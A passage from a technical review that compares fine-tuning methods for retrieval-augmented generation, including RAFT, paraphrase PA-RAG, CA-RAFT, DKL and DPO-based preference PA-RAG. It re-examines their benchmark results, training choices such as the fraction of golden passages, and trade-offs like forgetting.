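| RAFT without reasoning | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | 86.56 | 83.21 |

Leaving aside the last row, RAFT has the best score of any fine-tuned or untuned Llama-2 on all five sets, but the margin is large on only two. Against the better of the two closed-book rows, it gains 28.9 points on HotpotQA and 12.9 on Hugging Face. The gains on the other three are 1.7 points on PubMedQA, 0.3 on TensorFlow Hub and 0.01 on Torch Hub. The Torch Hub result is a tie, since every Torch Hub score in the table fits a test of 186 questions, and 158 correct answers would be 84.946%, which is 84.94 when truncated and 84.95 when rounded.

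The paper's text makes RAFT's gains look bigger by comparing it with weaker baselines. It cites a lead of 31.41 points over closed-book fine-tuning on Hugging Face, but this is the lead over the closed-book model when it is given retrieved passages. That model scores 42.59% with the passages and 61.06% without them. The 76.35-point gain the paper cites on Torch Hub is over the untuned Llama-2, which rarely produced a correct call.

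On HotpotQA, RAFT is still 6.2 points behind GPT-3.5 with retrieval, a larger model that had no training on the collection. RAFT beats GPT-3.5 by wide margins on the three software sets, but so does closed-book fine-tuning, which uses no passages. Good scores on those sets seem to depend on knowing a fixed catalogue and the expected form of a call, which a model can learn without learning to read retrieved text. The table has no row for the RAFT model without passages, so it's impossible to tell how much of its 84.95% on Torch Hub came from the documents and how much from memory. The table also doesn't separate questions where retrieval succeeded from those where it failed.

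The untuned model's near-zero scores mostly reflect the form of its answers. Zhang and colleagues themselves attributed its poor performance to an answering style that didn't match the reference answers. In *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the chat version of the same model on HotpotQA and ignored capital letters, punctuation and articles when comparing answers. Their untuned model scored 15.06% without passages and 8.72% with them, compared with 0.54% and 0.03% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

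The closed-book baseline changed even more. With passages, it scored 27.40% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, compared with 4.41% in the original table. Their RAFT model scored 39.48%, close to the original 35.28%, so RAFT's lead over closed-book fine-tuning with retrieval shrank from 30.9 points to 12.1, which is still a solid gain. Zhao and colleagues kept the golden passage in every training prompt, so none of this gain came from distractor-only prompts.

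### How much the reasoning adds

RAFT differs from the closed-book baseline by adding both passages to the prompt and reasoning to the target. The last row of the table helps separate the two effects. Reasoning added 5.0 points on PubMedQA, 9.7 on HotpotQA, 14.9 on Hugging Face and 3.7 on TensorFlow Hub. On Torch Hub it lowered the score by 1.6 points, which is three questions if the test had 186.

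Without reasoning in its training targets, RAFT scores below the better closed-book baseline on three of the five datasets, by 3.3 points on PubMedQA, 2.0 on Hugging Face and 3.4 on TensorFlow Hub. Mixing golden passages with distractors produces a clear gain by itself only on HotpotQA, where it raises the score from 6.38% to 25.62%. Adding reasoning raises that score by another ten points. On Hugging Face, RAFT beats the closed-book model only when the targets include reasoning.

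Zhang and colleagues note that the answers in the software datasets already included reasoning. The step-by-step text for those datasets may therefore differ from the quoting style GPT-4 used for the others. The closed-book model may also have trained on some of that text, so the comparison is cleanest for HotpotQA and PubMedQA.

Zhao and colleagues repeated this test as well. On HotpotQA, reasoning raised their score from 28.74% to 39.48%, close to the original gain. When they gave the model only the golden passages, reasoning raised the score from 52.38% to 54.20%, a gain of 1.8 points instead of 10.7. So reasoning helped much more when the model had to find the useful passages among distractors. That fits the way the target is built, because the model must pick out and copy a relevant sentence before answering.

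Zhang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which short answers let the training error fall too quickly. In March 2024 they wrote that this could make training diverge, and in June that the model begins to overfit, fitting its training answers too closely to do well on new questions. Both explanations could be partly right, since a longer target also gives the model more to learn from each question.

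RAFT can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, as it did in the example Zhang and colleagues chose to show its advantage. The question asks for a screenwriter credited on the film *Evolution* who also worked on a film with Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. According to the passages, David Weissman wrote both *Evolution* and *The Family Man*, and Cage and Leoni starred in *The Family Man*. The closed-book model answered "The Family Man", which is not a person. RAFT's answer, "David Weissman", counts as fully correct in accuracy scores, but its explanation put Cage and Leoni in *Evolution* and marked no quotations from the passages.

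### How often to leave out the golden passage

To choose P, the fraction of training examples that include the golden document, Zhang and colleagues trained models at different values of P on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They had expected 100% to be best, because the model would always have a useful document to read. The best value was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. In the same passage, they write that P = 80% seems to improve performance, which is probably why people often repeat 80% as RAFT's rule. But 80% wasn't the best value for any of the three datasets, and they do not state which P they used for the main results.

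The test also gives limited guidance on choosing P. Every test prompt contained the golden passage and four distractors, so the test didn't measure accuracy after failed retrieval, the situation that distractor-only training prompts most obviously prepare a model for. A system whose retriever misses the golden passage 40% of the time might do best at a lower P than these results suggest, but this experiment can't show the right value.

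It is less clear why leaving out golden passages would ever help when the test always supplies them. The model may use facts it learned in training to supplement what it reads, since the test covers the same documents. Or P may make little difference in this range, and the best values may be due to chance. The best value varied from 40% to 100% across three question sets that all draw on Wikipedia, as one would expect if the differences were small. The experiment covered only general-knowledge questions, not the medical and software questions that RAFT is meant for.

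A low P may also make a model less likely to follow its passages, as faulty training passages did in Li and colleagues' KAFT experiments. When P is 40%, the other 60% of training prompts don't support their target answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test their models on passages that contradict what the models had memorised.

Later users of the recipe have mostly picked a value and kept to it:

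| Source | Golden fraction P | Distractors beside the golden passage |
|---|---|---|
| *RAFT*, best values in its experiment | 40%, 60% or 100% | 4 |
| *RAFT*, sample command | 100% | 3 |
| LlamaIndex, default | 100% | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 4 |
| Amiraz and colleagues, hard training set | 50% | 4 |
| Deußer and colleagues | 70% | 3 |

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a later test of P, comparing training near its two extremes. They tested every model with the top five search results for each question. One version used a golden training passage whenever the top 20 results included one, which is close to P = 100%. Another used a passage from the search results for a different question, which is close to P = 0%. Averaged over four question sets, exact match for Llama-2-7B was 39.3% after golden training and 39.8% after irrelevant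 training, and for Llama-3-8B it was 46.0% and 45.9%. Training on a passage picked at random from the question's own search results did better than either, at 41.1% for Llama-2-7B and 48.3% for Llama-3-8B.

In this test, moving P from one end of the scale to the other changed the average by half a point or less. Ding and colleagues compared models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights and found that the better training material depended on model size. Golden passages worked better for models with up to 3 billion weights, and random search results became more effective as models grew. They suggest that small models need to see the answer directly, while larger ones already read well enough to learn from imperfect passages.

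This result is hard to reconcile with that of Schumacher and colleagues, whose Llama-3-8B largely stopped using golden passages after training only on irrelevant ones. Ding and colleagues trained the same model on irrelevant passages alone, and it did better than the untuned version. Schumacher and colleagues asked only about dated events and gave the model a single kind of passage at a time, while Ding and colleagues tested on general questions with five search results. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has settled which one does.

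As with the 80% rule, the number of distractors Zhang and colleagues used differs from the numbers that tested best. The best number beside the golden passage was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, but they used four throughout their experiments. Training with no distractors did poorly, which agrees with the other results on golden-only training, so the evidence for including some distractors is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

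The kind of distractor probably matters at least as much. The Berkeley and LlamaIndex programs pick distractors at random from the same file, and neither checks that they lack the answer. In a long document that repeats its main facts, a distractor may well contain the answer, which makes the true golden fraction higher than the setting. Amiraz and colleagues also showed in experiments that random passages are easier to dismiss than the mistakes of a real search engine. Deußer and colleagues took distractors from their own retriever so that the model would train on the kinds of errors it would meet in use.

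### The same documents in training and testing

Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to testing on the same set of documents used in training. They write that earlier work on fine-tuning for retrieval allows the test documents to differ from the training documents. In the interview, Zhang and Patil added that the model's knowledge depends on the documents it trained on, while its behaviour carries over to other domains "to a certain extent".

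The restriction explains the distractor-only prompts, which train the model to memorise answers. Memorising a sentence from a manual is useful only if users will ask about it. But because the weights keep the old text, updating the index is no longer enough when a document changes. If The Oberoi Group moved its head office, a RAFT model could read the new city when retrieval succeeded, but when retrieval failed it might still answer "Delhi" and quote the outdated page as support.

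RAFT prepares a model by training it on the documents it will be tested on, but other researchers treat this overlap as a flaw in the test. Deußer and colleagues worked with a public set of questions on the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, in which the training and test questions drew on some of the same documents. They argue that a model that has seen one question about a document has in effect seen the passage that answers another, and they call this leakage. They therefore split the 40 documents between training and test, and dropped 989 question-passage pairs that would have spanned both sets.

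RAFT training still raised the answer scores of all three adapted models. It used only 150 to 200 examples, under 1% of those available, and the test documents were new to the models, so the gain can't have come from memorised rules and must reflect a change in how the models write answers. The scores come from RePASs, which measures how well an answer's sentences follow from the retrieved rules and how many of the rules' obligations the answer covers. However, RePASs is a weak guide to whether a model has used its passages. A closed-book model, which received no passages, scored within 0.011 of the full system, although its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations.

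## How paraphrase PA-RAG shows each question with and without its source

Before training starts, RAFT fixes whether each question's prompt will include the golden passage and which single answer will be the target. Bhushan and colleagues at IBM Research argue that both choices leave gaps in what the model learns. Their method, paraphrase PA-RAG, gives each question roughly five answers and shows some of those answers with the source passage and others without it. Like RAFT, it assumes a known collection of documents.

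### Two faults in RAFT's training data

A model that always sees the Oberoi question with the Delhi passage can learn to copy the answer without storing it. If the question only appears with distractors, the model has to store the fact, but it also practises ignoring passages, for this question and perhaps for others like it. Bhushan and colleagues call this conditional memorisation bias. A model trained on a manual this way would remember some parts and need to look up others, depending on which format each question got.

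Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found the same failure to memorise in a different setting. They wrote 75 made-up news items, such as a new record in the 100 metres, and had Qwen2.5 models write questions and answers about them. Fine-tuning on those pairs taught the models much of the news, but when the news item came earlier in the same training conversation, the models learned almost nothing, whatever their size. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. They attribute it to the context making the answer predictable, which leaves the model nothing to learn from it. They also found that as a model got better at answering questions about the news unaided, it sometimes got worse at using the news when the prompt contained it, although longer training often restored this skill.

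The other fault, canonical answer overfitting, comes from having only one fixed answer per question. The model can lower its error by memorising the answer's exact wording, including incidental style, and may then fail to express the fact in a different sentence. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes this as a familiar problem, as models that have memorised a fact word for word often fail when the prompt is rephrased. It also finds that some further training can make these memories usable.

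Bhushan and colleagues took their remedy from research on pre-training, when a model first learns from raw text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of many people, worded once or in several ways, and then fine-tuned them to answer questions about some of those people. Accuracy on the remaining people, reported in a companion part of *Physics of Language Models*, was 9.7% when each person had a single biography and over 96% when each had five with their sentences shuffled. When the training mixed questions and answers with the biographies from the start, a single wording was enough for more than 85%. RAFT's training data consists entirely of questions and answers, so a single wording would probably do less harm there.

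Earlier fine-tuning work also gave some evidence for paraphrasing. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), ordinary fine-tuning on new material made Llama-2 significantly worse, and adding paraphrases of the material helped. Park and colleagues' results are less encouraging for paraphrasing by itself. In one comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, training on reworded statements of the news was ineffective, while training on questions and answers about it worked well. Paraphrase PA-RAG combines the two by rewording the answers to questions.

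### From a manual to a training set

Bhushan and colleagues used two IBM technical books, one on automating storage systems and one on running the Red Hat OpenShift software on IBM mainframes. IBM published both in 2024, after the training of the model they planned to tune, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They built the training data as follows:

1. Treat each chapter as a document, and cut any chapter longer than 8,000 tokens into chunks of 4,000.
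2. Prompt a larger model, Mixtral-8x22B, several times per chunk to write question-and-answer pairs that cover as much of the text as possible. This produced 5,122 pairs for Book 1 and 33,570 for Book 2. Split them at random into training, validation and test sets.
3. Show Mixtral each training question again with its chunk and ask for differently worded answers, up to five per question. The average was 4.6.
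4. For each question-and-answer pair separately, decide at random whether the prompt will include the golden passage among distractors or contain distractors only.
5. Put a domain identifier in front of the question, a short phrase such as "This question is from" followed by the name of the domain. Use the same phrase at test time.
6. Add a replay buffer, which is a set of general-purpose prompts with the untuned model's own replies as targets.

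The random draw in step 4 does two jobs at once. Because it applies to each answer separately, the Oberoi question might appear three times with the Delhi passage and twice without it, each time with a different target sentence. For a question q with answers a₁ to a₅ and contexts c₁ to c₅, training minimises

−[log P(a₁ | q, c₁) + … + log P(a₅ | q, c₅)].

Memorising a single sentence can't make all five answers likely, so the model does best by learning the fact they share. It also has to give that fact whether or not the passage is there.

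Random assignment does not guarantee that every question appears in both formats. Bhushan and colleagues chose the golden fraction P by validation loss, which gave 60% for Book 1 and 40% for Book 2. At either value, if each answer's format is drawn only once, a question with five answers has about a 9% chance (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) of having all five in the same format. With four answers, the chance is about 16%. The method therefore greatly reduces conditional memorisation bias, but some questions still appear only with or only without their source, as in RAFT.

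The method varies the answers but not the wording of each question. This may matter because a manual's readers will ask for the same fact in many ways, and five answers to one fixed question give the model no practice with them. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found, in experiments on small Pythia models, that the context in which a model learns a new fact affects which forms of request can later elicit it.

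The domain identifier is a phrase meant to separate the new knowledge from the rest of the model's memory. Bhushan and colleagues suggest that, without it, the model may return to roughly its earlier behaviour. The replay buffer protects the model's other skills. Its prompts cover categories such as code, mathematics, reasoning, safety and writing, and its targets are the model's own earlier replies. These replies are already highly probable under the untuned weights, so training on them changes little at first. Once the new material pulls the model away from its old behaviour, they pull it back. They also stand in for Mistral's original tuning data, which Bhushan and colleagues did not have. Li and colleagues' KAFT used the model's earlier answers as targets too, but to make it ignore irrelevant passages.

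### CA-RAFT, a version with one answer per question

Bhushan and colleagues also built CA-RAFT (context-augmented RAFT) to test varied context without varied wording. It keeps a single answer per question and combines three copies of the training set. One copy shows every question with its golden passage, another shows every question with only distractors, and the third is an ordinary RAFT mixture.

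The paper writes RAFT(p), where the corruption probability p is the share of questions that lose their golden passage, so P = 1 − p. By that definition, RAFT(0) is the copy where every prompt has a golden passage. The paper's description of CA-RAFT reverses this, with only irrelevant contexts in RAFT(0) and only relevant ones in RAFT(1). This section follows the definition, because a later experiment in the paper also uses p as the chance of a distractor-only prompt. The slip makes no difference to CA-RAFT itself, which includes both copies.

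If the three copies are the same size, the golden fraction of the whole set is (1 + P)/3, where P is the golden fraction of the RAFT copy. Bhushan and colleagues got their best results with P at 80% on Book 1 and 60% on Book 2, which gives overall golden fractions of 60% and 53%. CA-RAFT's overall fraction stays between one third and two thirds for any P, so it cannot reach the extremes at which Schumacher and colleagues' models lost the ability to read or to ignore passages.

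### Results on the two books

At test time, every model received the five best-matching passages, except in one closed-book run, which used none. Mixtral graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage it accepted. By Bhushan and colleagues' loose definition, retrieval succeeded if at least one passage came from the right document.

| | Book 1, success | Book 1, failure | Book 1, all | Book 2, success | Book 2, failure | Book 2, all |
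|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 93.4 | 61.1 | 80.7 | 73.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 |
| Closed-book, no passages | 84.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 70.3 |
| Closed-book, with passages | 86.8 | 71.9 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| RAFT | 87.2 | 76.0 | 82.8 | 78.0 | 73.1 | 76.2 |
| CA-RAFT | 88.4 | 80.2 | 85.2 | 78.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Paraphrase PA-RAG | 98.1 | 91.0 | 95.3 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 |

On Book 1, RAFT answered only about nine more questions correctly than the untuned model, because it did worse when retrieval succeeded, and this cancelled much of its gain when retrieval failed. Paraphrase PA-RAG answered 62 more questions correctly than the untuned model. The percentages are consistent with 258 retrieval successes and 167 failures, and 50 of the 62 extra correct answers came when retrieval failed.

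RAFT's break-even retrieval success rate on Book 1, about 0.71, is one case of a general formula. Write L for the accuracy a trained model loses after successful retrieval and G for what it gains after failure. The two sides balance when r × L = (1 − r) × G, so the break-even rate is

r* = G / (G + L).

For CA-RAFT, which gains 19.1 points after failure and loses 5.0 after success, r* is 0.79.

When Llama-3.3-70B graded the same replies, RAFT gained 22.0 points where retrieval failed and lost 6.5 where it succeeded, which moves its break-even to 0.77. RAFT has no break-even on Book 2 because it beat the untuned model in both cases. Paraphrase PA-RAG has no break-even on either book under either grader. Bhushan and colleagues report the same trends for the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama-2.

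The experiment makes the trained models look better than they would in a real deployment, because the test questions come from the same generated pool as the training questions. Book 1 is 15,225 words long according to *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, so its pool of 5,122 pairs has about one question for every three words. Many test questions must therefore closely resemble training questions. That would help explain why the closed-book model scored 84.0% on Book 1 without any passages, slightly above RAFT with them. This sort of drilling suits a company that wants a model to know one manual, but its staff will not phrase their questions the way Mixtral does.

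The other feature is the RAFT baseline, which Bhushan and colleagues trained on the plain generated answers. They mention none of the quoted reasoning that Zhang and colleagues put in RAFT's targets. The table therefore compares paraphrase PA-RAG with RAFT's mixture of passages and not with the complete method, in which the quoted reasoning accounted for much of the gain in the original experiments.

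### Varied wording against varied context

Paraphrase PA-RAG changes several things at once, and Bhushan and colleagues retrained it on Book 1 with parts removed. One run used a single answer per question. Another kept all of each question's answers but put them in the same format, so the wording varied while the context stayed fixed. The table gives token recall in percent.

| | All questions | Retrieval success | Retrieval failure |
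|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase PA-RAG | 77.6 | 80.3 | 73.4 |
| Several answers, one format per question | 76.2 | 79.5 | 71.1 |
| One answer per question | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.8 |

Fixing the context lowered the score by 1.4 points overall and by 2.3 points after failed retrieval. Using only one answer per question lowered it by 5.6 points, but that run also lost the varied context, because a question with one answer can appear in only one format. Subtracting the 1.4 points for context leaves about 4.2 points for the extra answers. CA-RAFT's 1.9-point lead over RAFT in recall on Book 1 gives a similar estimate of the benefit of varied context. Its lead on Book 1 is 2.4 points when Mixtral grades the answers and zero when Llama does.

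On these figures, canonical answer overfitting looks like the more serious fault, but the experiment can't quite establish that, because the extra answers also more than quadrupled the number of training pairs and covered more of the book. Bhushan and colleagues calculated that a single answer per question covered 84.4% of Book 1's tokens, and several answers covered 93.6%. Some of the 4.2 points may come from the additional training or from facts that appeared only in the added answers. A fairer comparison would have repeated the single answers until the amount of training matched, or put the same effort into new questions.

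The domain identifier made little difference. Without it, recall was 1.1 points lower, Llama's scores were 1.2 points higher, and Mixtral's were 0.7 points lower, a difference of three questions out of 425.

Another experiment pushed conditional memorisation bias to an extreme. Bhushan and colleagues gave every question from chapters 1 to 3 of Book 1 only distractors, and every question from chapters 4 and 5 its golden passage. Again in token recall:

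| | Chapters 1–3, success | Chapters 1–3, failure | Chapters 4–5, success | Chapters 4–5, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format fixed by chapter | 76.0 | 71.3 | 79.1 | 68.1 |
| Paraphrase PA-RAG | 79.9 | 70.9 | 80.5 | 75.0 |

The losses appear where the theory predicts. On chapters 4 and 5, which the model had always seen with their sources, recall after failed retrieval was 6.9 points below paraphrase PA-RAG's. On chapters 1 to 3, which it had never seen with their sources, recall after successful retrieval was 3.9 points below. The other two combinations of chapters and retrieval outcome differ by 1.4 points or less. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the model learned to always ignore the context for the early chapters. That is probably too strong, since the model still scored higher on those chapters when retrieval succeeded. The effect is real, but a normal RAFT run scatters the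 two formats across every chapter, so the 1.4-point loss from giving each question one fixed format is a better estimate of what RAFT users lose.

Oestreich, Bley and colleagues (2026) report an independent test in *Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to expand a short request for an electronic device into a full project description. To grade a reply, a pipeline of language models broke it into individual claims and checked them against a reference text. The table gives F1, which combines the share of the reply's claims that were correct with the share of the reference that the reply covered.

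| Trained on | No passages | Golden passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 61.3 | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| No passages | 68.3 | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| Golden passages | 64.9 | 66.1 | 31.7 |
| Each request with golden and with irrelevant passages | 67.5 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Each request in four versions | 69.6 | 68.3 | 70.1 |

Oestreich and colleagues label the fourth row PA-RAG, but each request has only one target text, so the method is closer to CA-RAFT. The model trained only on golden passages did much worse when the passages were irrelevant, as Schumacher and colleagues' model did. About 39% of its claims then came from the irrelevant passages, compared with 3% for the model trained on both formats. Training on both formats also scored 2.7 points higher than golden-only training when the test passages were good. That lead is modest with 128 test cases per column, and the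 untuned model's scores varied by up to about 1.5 points between runs. The model in the last row also trained for twice as many steps as the others.

These results support half of the argument about conditional memorisation, that always showing the source teaches the model to trust whatever is in the prompt. The golden-only model still learned from training, since it beat the untuned model when both answered without passages. However, the test projects were new to every model, so this experiment could measure general knowledge of electronics but not recall of particular training documents, where contextual shadowing should show up.

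### Forgetting general skills

Fine-tuning on one manual can damage abilities that have nothing to do with it, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Bhushan and colleagues checked for it with four public benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, HellaSwag for common sense and TruthfulQA for resistance to popular misconceptions. The untuned Mistral averaged 56.4. After training on Book 1, the averages changed as follows:

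| Training | Change in average |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | −5.7 |
| RAFT | −5.4 |
| CA-RAFT | −6.4 |
| Paraphrase PA-RAG without the replay buffer | −3.1 |
| Paraphrase PA-RAG | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase PA-RAG with one answer per question | −0.6 |

CA-RAFT forgot the most, so showing each question in both formats does not help preserve general skills. It may even make forgetting worse, because it triples the training data on a narrow subject. The replay buffer recovered 1.9 points, but paraphrase PA-RAG lost less than RAFT even without it. The remaining differences between those two are the extra answers and the domain identifier. With the buffer in place, extra answers slightly increased forgetting, and removing the identifier increased it by only 0.1 points. No run removed both the buffer and the identifier, so it is unclear why paraphrase PA-RAG forgot less than RAFT without the buffer. On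 Book 2, paraphrase PA-RAG lost 1.8 points and RAFT lost 4.8.

The buffer slightly lowered scores in the new domain when retrieval failed. With Mixtral as the grader, the score was 91.0% with the buffer and 92.8% without it, which Bhushan and colleagues attribute to the model having less need to retain old skills. They also credit the buffer with better reading, because token recall after successful retrieval fell by 1.1 points when they removed it. The graders' scores did not fall, however. Mixtral gave 98.1% with and without the buffer, and Llama gave a slightly higher score without it.

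The damage looks milder on a newer model. *DKL* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Book 1 and tested it on five harder benchmarks. The untuned model averaged 19.85, the RAFT model 18.90 and the paraphrase PA-RAG model 18.69. The follow-up's description of paraphrase PA-RAG mentions the extra answers but no replay buffer. If it used none, that would explain why the method lost its lead over RAFT here. In the original experiments, paraphrase PA-RAG also protected what the model already knew about the subject, since RAFT fell below the untuned model on a small set of Wikipedia questions and paraphrase PA-RAG did not.

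### The same team's second look

*DKL* mainly proposes a competing method. Most chat models start as a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and are then tuned to follow instructions. DKL trains a LoRA addition on the base model, using the raw text of the book and a small number of questions, then attaches it to the chat model to add knowledge without disturbing its instruction tuning. For comparison, the team reran RAFT and paraphrase PA-RAG on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also dropped badly formed questions from the test sets, which cut Book 1 from 425 to 313 questions and Book 2 from 2,269 to 1,554, and added ten articles from QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with five passages in the prompt, as marked by Llama-3.3-70B.

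| | Untuned | RAFT | Paraphrase PA-RAG | DKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Book 1 | 71.8 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| Mistral, Book 2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| Mistral, QuALITY | 50.4 | 43.2 | 38.8 | 54.6 |
| Llama, Book 1 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 |
| Llama, Book 2 | 59.9 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama, QuALITY | 47.4 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 52.0 |

Paraphrase PA-RAG still leads RAFT on Book 1, by about five points on each model. On Book 2, RAFT is slightly ahead, whereas paraphrase PA-RAG led by ten points in the original experiment. Both methods had much less training data than in that experiment. The paraphrase PA-RAG set for Book 1 had 1,107 question-and-answer pairs, counting every paraphrase, while the original experiment used a pool of 5,122 questions with several answers each. Generating eight times as much data raised paraphrase PA-RAG's accuracy on Book 1 by more than 10%, so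 the method depends heavily on how thoroughly the questions cover the text.

The follow-up also weakens the case for memorisation on Book 1. The untuned Mistral answered 53.7% of the cleaned questions with no passages, although the book is newer than the knowledge the team expected the model to have. Presumably it could answer many of them from general familiarity with storage systems and scripting. The untuned model's failures after unsuccessful retrieval, which gave RAFT its advantage in the first paper, therefore came partly from not using what it already knew. RAFT's loss in reading also disappeared. Both tuned methods beat the untuned model on the cleaned Book 1 questions whether or not retrieval succeeded, so there is no break-even point to calculate.

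The result reversed on QuALITY. After successful retrieval, the untuned Mistral scored 82.3%, RAFT 68.0% and paraphrase PA-RAG 59.0%. After failed retrieval, RAFT and paraphrase PA-RAG beat the untuned model by 0.9 and 1.4 points, well inside the margin of error. With those figures, paraphrase PA-RAG would outscore the untuned model overall only if retrieval failed about 94% of the time.

Bhushan and colleagues traced the problem to the generated questions. One article discusses short-term and long-term risks of AI in similar proportions, but the question generator repeatedly produced questions about the short-term risk and only one about the long-term risk. Models trained on these questions often gave the short-term risk when asked about the long-term one, even when the retrieved passages contained the right answer. Paraphrasing each answer five times preserves this imbalance, and randomly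 choosing between formats doesn't correct it.

Smaller models gained little from either method. On Book 1, Qwen3-0.6B went from 40.7% untuned to 42.6% with paraphrase PA-RAG, and SmolLM2-1.7B went from 39.3% to 38.6%. Both changes are smaller than the standard error of about 2.8 points.

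## Training with preferences and rewards

RAFT and paraphrase PA-RAG teach by imitation. They raise the probability of good answers, but none of their training examples mark an answer as bad. Several methods from 2024 onwards add that information. Some give the model two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better, while others let the model write its own answers and reward the correct ones.

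### What imitation leaves out

Suppose the prompt for the Oberoi question contains the passage about Delhi and the one about the Jakarta hotel, and the target is "Delhi". Raising the probability of "Delhi" lowers the combined probability of all other answers, but it doesn't specifically penalize "Jakarta", the wrong answer that the distractor suggests. Imitation also rewards the model equally whether it arrives at "Delhi" by reading carefully or by copying the first city in the prompt.

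Wu and colleagues, who devised the preference-training method PA-RAG, add that the two skills a generator needs conflict, because it must use more of the passages to give complete answers but ignore more of them to resist noise. They argue that imitation alone can't teach a model how to balance the two.

This argument is plausible but not decisive, because Schumacher and colleagues' Llama-3-8B learned both skills through imitation alone, using a mixed training set. Experiments are needed to show whether training on wrong answers adds anything beyond a good mixture.

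### Direct preference optimisation

Most of these methods use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. If P is the model in training and P₀ is a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model, the loss is

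L = −log σ( β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near the reference.

At the start P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference becomes log 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less and less effect on training.

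The formula comes from a model of human choice. Assume that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The model that collects the most reward, minus a penalty β for drifting from the reference, is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(P / P₀) + β log Z(x). Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the two rewards, and the loss above is what remains. Trainers therefore don't need a separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during training.

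The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster. Carelessly chosen pairs can therefore teach the model something unintended, as two of the experiments below show.

### Preference PA-RAG

Wu and colleagues first train the generator by imitation to use and cite passages. They take questions from Natural Questions, WebQuestions and ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have several right answers. For each question, they retrieve 100 passages and keep up to five that together contain every reference answer. ChatGPT-3.5 then writes a reply with citations, using the reference answers as hints. A checking model tests whether each cited passage supports its claim. If it doesn't, a program tries every combination of the passages in the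 prompt until one supports the claim, and removes any citation the claim doesn't need. This produced 58,858 examples.

Three rounds of DPO follow, each with its own kind of pair:

| Stage | Passages in the prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Up to five golden | ChatGPT's full answer with checked citations | The tuned model's incomplete answer after losing some of the golden passages | 11,788 |
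| Robustness | Up to five golden, plus two distractors from the same search and two from other questions | The full answer written without the noise | The tuned model's incomplete answer to the noisy prompt | 13,399 |
| Citation quality | The passages, plus the reply up to a faulty citation | The corrected citation | The faulty citation | 22,525 |

In the completeness stage, Wu and colleagues imitate a model that overlooks passages. They delete some passages from the prompt, collect the incomplete answer, and pair it with the full prompt as the rejected answer. The citation numbers in the answers have to change to match the full prompt. All the rejected answers came from Llama-2-7B, so the two other models in the study, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, learned to avoid another model's mistakes.

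One test question was who played Ingrid on the television series *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*. Before the preference stages, Llama-2-13B named Erika Flores, who played a different character and was the subject of another passage in the prompt. Afterwards it correctly named Ashley Jones and Jennifer Youngs and cited the right passage, though it added a sentence about Flores's real role.

Every training prompt contains a golden passage, so PA-RAG teaches a model to filter its passages but not to fall back on memory. Of the eight cases, it covers only those in the top row. When retrieval fails, the model has only its earlier training to rely on, plus a new habit of citing a passage for each claim.

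Averaged over three models and four question sets, exact match rose by 14.0 points over the untuned models. Much of that gain came from Llama-2-13B, which improved by 22.5 points, against 9.3 for Llama-2-7B and 10.1 for Llama-3-8B, because it had scored below Llama-2-7B on every set before training. Wu and colleagues' lenient version of exact match favours replies that mention many names, which the completeness stage encourages. GPT-3.5, used as a second judge, preferred the final models to the versions with only instruction tuning in 65% to 75% of comparisons.

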